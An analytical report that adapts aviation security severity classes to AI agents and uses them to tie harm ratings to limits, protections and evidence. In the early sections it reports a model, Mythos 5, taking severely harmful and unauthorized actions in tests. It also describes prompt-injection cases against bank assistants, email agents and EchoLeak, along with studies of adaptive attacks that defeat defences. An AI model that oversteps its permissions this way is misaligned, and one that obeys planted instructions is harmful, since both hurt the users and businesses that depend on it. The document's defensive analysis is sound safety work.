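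Difficulty is harder to rate. An outsider has to gain access, but an agent already has its user's permissions and may be quite skilled. But its developer can run it thousands of times, which no one can do with a hostile group. When Anthropic recreated the package exercise in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against about 30% for two newer models. These figures are closer to a failure rate than anything available for attackers. They are still a poor estimate for ordinary use, because the exercise instructed the models to attack, and the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

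Clear limits on an agent's access may not be enough to grade its harms either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet. The testers had connected it deliberately, so a mistaken connection can't explain the result. An analyst grading an agent should therefore consider what it could do with its permissions as well as what an outsider might tell it to do.

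### Harm added up over many users

An attack on aircraft can be worse when many aeroplanes share a flaw, and agents have the same problem on a larger scale. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a flaw that their security company, Blue41, found while testing the assistant of Bunq, a European bank with more than 20 million customers. An attacker could send a customer €0.02 with instructions in the payment description. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant would read the description and could present a convincing phishing message inside the bank's own app.

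At two cents each, reaching 100,000 customers would cost €2,000. If one in a hundred then lost €300, the total loss would be €300,000. Someone earning €100 a day would lose three days' income, so each loss would be major, and a grader who assessed customers one at a time would never give a more severe rating. The victim and loss figures are invented, and the case study reports a test rather than an actual theft.

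Adding up every harm would cause a different problem. If a fault cost each of the bank's 20 million customers one cent, the total would be €200,000, but no customer would be noticeably worse off. A sensible rule would not add up minor harms to different people. It would raise the class by one step if a single planted message could do major or hazardous harm to, say, 1,000 people before anyone stopped it. Under this rule, the phishing attack would be rated hazardous. The figure of 1,000 is arbitrary, and regulators would have to set the actual threshold.

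The objection that aircraft manufacturers don't know how many aeroplanes they will sell applies less to online assistants, because the company that runs one can count its users. It can also often repair every copy at once. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, and customers had to do nothing. But central repair isn't always fast. Aim Security had a working attack in January 2025, and Microsoft didn't finish the fix until May. More than 10,000 businesses were using Microsoft's assistant by mid-2024.

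Suppose a vendor sells the invoice-paying agent to 5,000 firms like the joinery business, and an attacker's email works on 1% of them. Fifty firms could each lose €150,000, or €7.5 million altogether, and some might close. Each owner would be right to rate an emptied account as hazardous, but the vendor would have to consider the ruin of many businesses, which is catastrophic on the draft scale. Neither the vendor nor any single firm can work out the total loss alone, because only the vendor knows how many firms use the agent and only each firm knows its own balance and payment limit.

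## Could a severity class decide which safeguards an AI agent needs?

On the draft scale, the joinery business's agent is hazardous as long as it can pay invoices by itself, because an outsider could use it to empty the company's account. In aviation, that class would determine how hard the attack has to be and which security assurance level (SAL) the protections need. For an AI agent, a class could determine three things:

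- limits on what the agent may do, such as a ceiling on payments or a ban on deleting files;
- the strength of the protections, meaning how much an attacker would need to get past them;
- the evidence that a developer has to produce to show that the protections work.

Aviation's severity classes determine how strong protections must be and what evidence is needed that they work. The classes affect limits on what a system can do only indirectly, for example when a manufacturer disconnects the wireless unit from the cabin network because no other measure would make the attack hard enough.

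A developer can raise one of the three without the others. A €20,000 cap on each payment is a strict limit that a tester can check in a minute by trying to pay €20,001. Training a model to ignore planted instructions puts no limit on the agent, and the developer needs a lot of testing to find out how well the training worked.

A severity class should set the amount of evidence required only if more work gives people better grounds for confidence. For the signature check on the navigation database, it does. Months of failed attacks add confidence because there is also a known reason they failed, which is that the attackers don't have the supplier's key. A model's resistance to planted instructions comes from training, and nobody can list in advance which instructions the model will refuse, so the evidence for that resistance comes almost entirely from tests.

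### How defences performed against adaptive attackers

Researchers often test a defence against prompt injection with a static set of attacks written before the defence was in place. In an adaptive test, the attackers can see how the defence responds and change their approach. Adaptive testing is much closer to refutation, the testing from an attacker's perspective that aviation requires for a SAL.

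*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes adaptive attacks on 12 recent defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks, which are attempts to get harmful material out of a model. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of most had found success rates near zero. Human attackers succeeded in every scenario, while the static attack succeeded in none. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a similar 2025 result by Zhan and colleagues, who got past all eight prompt-injection defences they tried, each more than half the time.

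*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) later reported a lower figure. The defences that did best in static tests let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks. Running every attack on every case would have cost too much, so the researchers used 40 cases in which the model was already vulnerable. The rate across all cases is therefore probably lower.

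Even a much lower rate may not be enough, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. If a defence stops 99% of planted messages and an attacker sends 100 different ones, each with an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) also notes that one success is enough, and found that the tests behind several published defences had included no adaptive attacks.

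The largest of these tests, reported in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), used an AI system as the attacker. The system used the responses to improve its attacks over hundreds of rounds, and made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from a model under nine arrangements of defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The exception was a filter in ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it. It leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The researchers also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with their default safety settings. All three revealed every secret, the first two within ten rounds.

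These experiments aren't a forecast of what would happen to the joinery business. Leaking a secret is a different failure from paying a false invoice, and newer models may resist attacks for longer. Some attackers in the studies also knew more about the defence than a stranger sending an email would, though a stranger could subscribe to the same assistant and practise attacks on it.

An aviation assessor would give a defence like this few points for difficulty, because anyone can email the owner at any time, preparation costs little more than a subscription, and software can do much of the skilled work. The level of threat would be high or very high, and the airliner matrix accepts those levels only when the effect is minor or there is no effect.

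### Improvements that developers report

Google reported in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) that its Gemini models became better at resisting attacks in general after it trained them on a much broader range of attacks and scenarios than people had written by hand. The paper also warns that adaptive attackers can overcome older defences, and that a model trained on a narrow set of attacks may fail against new ones even in the same scenario.

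This is a developer's account of its own model, but it is believable because the developer concedes so much. It also fits the April 2026 experiments, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer than the other two models to reveal its secrets. Training can make an attack slower and more expensive, but so far it has not stopped a persistent attacker, which a high severity class would require.

The June 2026 paper with the 40 cases suggests one reason. Existing defences tend to check whether a piece of text looks suspicious. The paper instead proposes checking whether the agent's next step serves the user's task. That should help when an agent meant to summarise mail starts inviting strangers to meetings. It would help much less with a convincing false invoice, because the owner asked the agent to pay invoices.

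### What the results mean for an assurance level

The adaptive tests served as refutation by showing that claims about a protection were wrong, so this kind of evidence is useful for AI agents. A regulator could reasonably reject any defence that had only passed static tests.

A high grade is harder to justify, even for a defence that has survived a long test. A developer can repair the code when testers find a flaw in a signature check, but when they break a model, the developer trains it on the successful attacks and hopes that it learns to resist others. *Beyond Pattern Matching* argues that this brings diminishing returns, since a detector that scores 10% better on a fixed test is typically no harder for an adaptive attacker to evade.

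Counting failed attacks doesn't solve this. If 15,000 attempts on the program-code filter produced no leak, the true rate would be below about one in 5,000 with 95% confidence, but only if future attacks resemble the ones in the test, and an attacker will look for one that doesn't. The filter is convincing because it applies a fixed rule in ordinary code, which planted text can't change. But the filter is narrow. It can look for a password in an answer, but it can't recognise a thief's account number without a list of genuine ones.

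As on an aircraft, the value of a second defence depends partly on how independent it is of the first. *Beyond Pattern Matching* recommends combining detectors that work in different ways, so that an attacker has to evade all of them at once. Two language models that miss the same attacks would add little to each other.

A sensible rule would limit how much a model's own resistance to attack counts as a safeguard, however much the developer has tested it. That resistance could count as additional hardening, much like a SAL 1 measure, but never as the protection relied on for a hazardous or catastrophic rating. The rule would undervalue a model that really could resist every attack, but nobody yet has a way to recognise one.

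### Restricting the agent instead

If testing can't justify enough confidence in the model, a high severity class could trigger limits on what a compromised agent can do. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends human approval before an agent permanently deletes data, sends communications or makes a payment. It also suggests approval for other high-stakes decisions and for unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's job.

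How an organisation enforces the limit matters as much as the limit itself. The framework advises using access controls to make a tool unavailable, rather than merely instructing the agent not to use it, because the agent may "forget" the instruction or an attacker may get around it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives similar advice and calls the surrounding controls a "security box". AWS has a commercial interest because it sells cloud services to companies that run agents, but the April 2026 experiments also support this advice.

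Privileges can also be separated. Singapore's framework recommends using several agents with narrow jobs instead of one with unrestricted access, and having them exchange structured data instead of free text. In the joinery business, one agent could read the mail and fill in a form with the supplier's name, the invoice number and the amount. A conventional program would then make the payment, taking the account number from a list that the owner keeps. If a thief sent an invoice in a real supplier's name, the money would go to that supplier's real account. The thief would gain nothing, but the owner could still be out €20,000 until the supplier returned it. Read strictly, the draft scale's reversibility rule would keep that loss at major, because the owner needs the supplier's consent to get the money back.

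Terminal 3, a data company in Hong Kong, describes a stricter arrangement for its payroll agent in one of the framework's case studies. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent may use and sets a maximum total transfer. Special hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The agent never sees salaries or bank details, so nobody can trick it into revealing them. This account comes from the company and includes no results from attempts to break the system.

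Restrictions like these make it possible to gather more useful evidence. Engineers can test a requirement such as "No payment to an account that is not on the list", and attackers can spend a fixed period trying to get around it. The severity class would set the limit, and something like a SAL would apply to the code that enforces it.

Limits on an agent also change its class, so the order of the steps matters. When the owner has to approve each payment, the agent drops from hazardous to major. If she then applied only the safeguards for a major rating, she might decide she no longer needed the approval step. The analyst should therefore rate the agent without the restriction first, and the restriction should have to meet the requirements of that higher class. Aviation does the same with a filter in the cabin gateway, whose SAL depends on what the filter protects, even if the gateway itself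 is harmless.

One objection to relying on limits is that analysts may overlook a route an attacker could use, such as the image address in EchoLeak. Another is that limits can require people to approve the agent's actions, which a company may have bought the agent to avoid.

The third is that people stop paying attention. Singapore's framework warns about alert fatigue and says that continuous human oversight of every task becomes impractical at scale. It suggests recording how often reviewers reject an action and how quickly they respond, since a low rejection rate may mean they approve everything. A low rate may also mean the agent rarely proposes a bad action. An organisation could tell the difference by mixing false requests in with real ones and counting how many the reviewers catch.

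### Who already ties safeguards to tiers

Singapore's government announced the framework in January 2026 at the World Economic Forum in Davos, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and IMDA updated it in May. The framework has no tiers of its own. It lists factors that affect the impact of a failure, including the agent's access to sensitive data and whether anyone can reverse its actions, and factors that affect likelihood, such as autonomy and task complexity. Organisations combine these as they see fit. The framework gives scheduling a meeting as an example of an easily reversible action, which is reasonable for office meetings but not for the owner's father's dialysis appointments.

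Two of its case studies do use tiers. Dayos, a company that automates business software, scores each type of request to its IT support agent on severity, reversibility and whether a human could realistically check each step. The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as repairs to connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer has to approve the fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. The case study reports a saving of $121,000 a year in licence fees but no error rate.

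The pharmaceutical company MSD sorts AI agents into five levels of agency, based on factors such as permissions, data and human oversight. Agents at low levels get a light review, while those at higher levels need an architecture review and, where appropriate, testing. MSD is also adding software that enforces its policies while an agent runs, and will not enable the highest levels until that software is in place.

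AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, written for its customers, divides agents into four scopes. According to Huang's *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, agents in the first scope have read-only access and follow a fixed path. Agents in the second need approval for every action, those in the third act on their own once a person starts them, and those in the fourth start their own work.

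| Scheme | What sets the tier | Number of tiers | What the top tier brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dayos | Severity, reversibility and feasibility of oversight, for each type of request | 3 | The agent may not act |
| MSD | Level of agency | 5 | Architecture review, testing and enforcement while the agent runs |
| AWS | Agency and human oversight | 4 | The most rigorous controls |
| TrustX ARC | Risk score and the agent's autonomy | 3 | Outside validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators |

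The last row comes from *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which covers agents that companies build themselves. Its lowest tier includes documentation, basic human oversight and logs, and its middle tier adds measures such as an emergency stop. The top tier may also require board approval. It is the closest of the four to a SAL, because an outsider has to check the work.

Dayos's way of assigning a class is the closest to aviation's, because it rates each job by its possible harm. The same agent can therefore work under different rules for different jobs. The AWS scopes instead measure freedom of action, so an agent that sorts newsletters on its own initiative would be in the fourth scope, while one that changes hospital doses with a nurse's approval would be in the second. In AWS's defense, the approval is itself a strong safeguard if the nurse reads what she approves.

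*Recursive Governance* (2026) puts harm and autonomy into one formula:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is impact (up to 10), A is autonomy (up to 5), and T is the risk from the agent's tools (up to 20), so the highest possible score is 38. Agents that score 28.5 or more are in the strictest tier, and those that score below 15.2 are in the most lenient. An agent with maximum impact and autonomy scores at least 30, which puts it in the strictest tier.

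However, multiplying impact by autonomy can place an agent with greater impact under looser rules. An agent with the maximum impact of 10 and the riskiest tools, but an autonomy of only 1, scores 6 + 8 = 14 and falls in the most lenient tier. An agent with an impact of 3, full autonomy and the same tools scores 9 + 8 = 17 and faces stricter rules. This happens because low autonomy nearly cancels the harm in the formula. Aviation avoids this by basing the class on the effect alone and giving credit for protections separately.

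*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) states most directly that evidence and oversight should increase with the risk of the deployment. It divides an agent's development into six phases, and the developer must confirm the risk tier and review a threat model before leaving the first. The required documents include a plan for the agent's tool permissions, so limits on the agent are part of the evidence.

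### How aviation treats machine learning itself

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that AI regulation lacks aviation's measurable thresholds, which depend on how critical a function is. Its example is the limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for flight control. Engineers apply that limit to random failures, not to programming mistakes or attacks, so copying aviation would not give AI agents a measured failure rate. Aviation regulators are also still working out what to ask of machine learning.

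EASA published its first draft specifications for trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, which it describes as a response to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. They are still a proposal. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded to them by September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that EASA planned to issue a second proposal in 2026, which will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. A joint EUROCAE and SAE document on AI is also unfinished, with a target date of 31 December 2026 (*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, 2026).

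In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sets out four levels of AI:

- Level 0 gathers and analyses information automatically, with no link to decisions.
- Level 1 assists a person who decides.
- Level 2 takes decisions or actions under human oversight.
- Level 3 operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

The levels describe authority, so they resemble the AWS scopes more than the severity classes. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade article on the proposal, EASA says it classifies AI systems by their authority and that safety impact is "an additional criterion" for adjusting the assurance requirements, as it is for conventional systems. A Level 1 system that supports a critical decision could therefore need more assurance than a Level 2 system with a trivial task.

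EASA also sets limits. It told Halldale that it would initially restrict how critical an AI system's function may be, and that safety-related systems may not keep learning while in use. According to 120magl's *Christmas Challenge*, an industry blog post, the draft rules cover only Levels 1 and 2 and exclude any system whose failure could be catastrophic. The exclusion is unconfirmed, but it would fit EASA's statement. If the post is right, systems in the top class would be excluded at first, whatever the evidence for their safety. EASA's guidance goes further than the draft rules, as its June concept paper (EASA, 2026) explores Level 3.

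For systems inside the limits, EASA wants a good deal of evidence. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), a developer has to define the system's operating conditions, show that the data represent them, and verify the system across all of them without gaps. EASA suggests dividing the conditions into small cells and checking each one, but ten conditions, such as height and visibility, with ten bands each make ten billion cells.

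An agent that reads email has no comparable list of conditions, because its input can be anything a person writes. Attackers add a further difficulty, because representative data show how a system behaves on the inputs it will usually receive, while an attacker deliberately chooses an unusual one.

EASA's approach to the tools that aviation companies use is more useful for agents. EASA wants the assurance effort to match both the safety risk and how much people rely on the output. If someone fully and independently verifies what a tool produces, the tool itself may not need qualification. Similarly, an owner could check each payment an agent prepares before it leaves the bank, and that restriction would take the place of evidence about the agent. Just tapping "approve" would not count as full and independent verification. EASA also writes that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough by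 itself, and it asks for workable arrangements for training, alerts and taking back control.

### A sketch of the link from class to safeguards

This illustrative table uses the classes of the draft agent scale. Each agent's class is the one it would have without any of the listed safeguards.

| Class | What the agent may do | Protections | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect or minor | Act alone | Ordinary access controls and the model's own resistance | A written record of the rating and its assumptions |
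| Major | Act alone within fixed limits, such as a payment cap and a list of approved recipients | Limits enforced by software outside the model | The developer's own attempts to get around the limits |
| Hazardous | Prepare the action, which a person then approves through a channel the agent can't reach | The approval, and a second limit that doesn't depend on it | Outside testers attack both, and planted false requests show how many the approver catches |
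| Catastrophic | Advise only, with independent checks on the advice | No connection from the agent to anything that could cause the harm | Outside confirmation that no route exists, repeated after every change |

A model's own resistance to manipulation counts as a safeguard only in the first row. From major upwards, protection depends mostly on the limits, and the evidence concerns them. There is no separate scale for the strength of the protections, because nobody can reliably score how hard an agent is to manipulate.

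For the joinery business, the hazardous row means the owner approves each payment in the bank's app and money can only go to suppliers on her list. The hospital's medicine agent would be rated hazardous if it could change one patient's dose, and catastrophic if it could change the doses for a whole ward. If rated catastrophic, it could only suggest changes, and a pharmacist would check each one against the prescription. A hospital might consider that too slow and argue for a lower class.

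The hazardous row is the weakest because it depends on a person's attention. Suppose a hospital tests a nurse by planting 100 false dose changes among the genuine ones, and the nurse catches 95. At that rate, one false change in 20 would get through, and a single one could kill a patient. The result also applies only to that nurse, on those shifts, with that many requests to read. Engineers can develop the software behind an approval screen to a high assurance level, but no equivalent level exists for the person looking at it. The aviation committees had a similar problem in 2025, when they couldn't agree on whether a SAL can apply to anything other than technology.

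The second limit in that row should make up for this, but in a small business it may depend on the same person. If the owner keeps the list of suppliers, an attacker can first send her false bank details for one of them. Once she has changed the list, the false invoice matches it, and the app shows her nothing unusual when she approves the payment.
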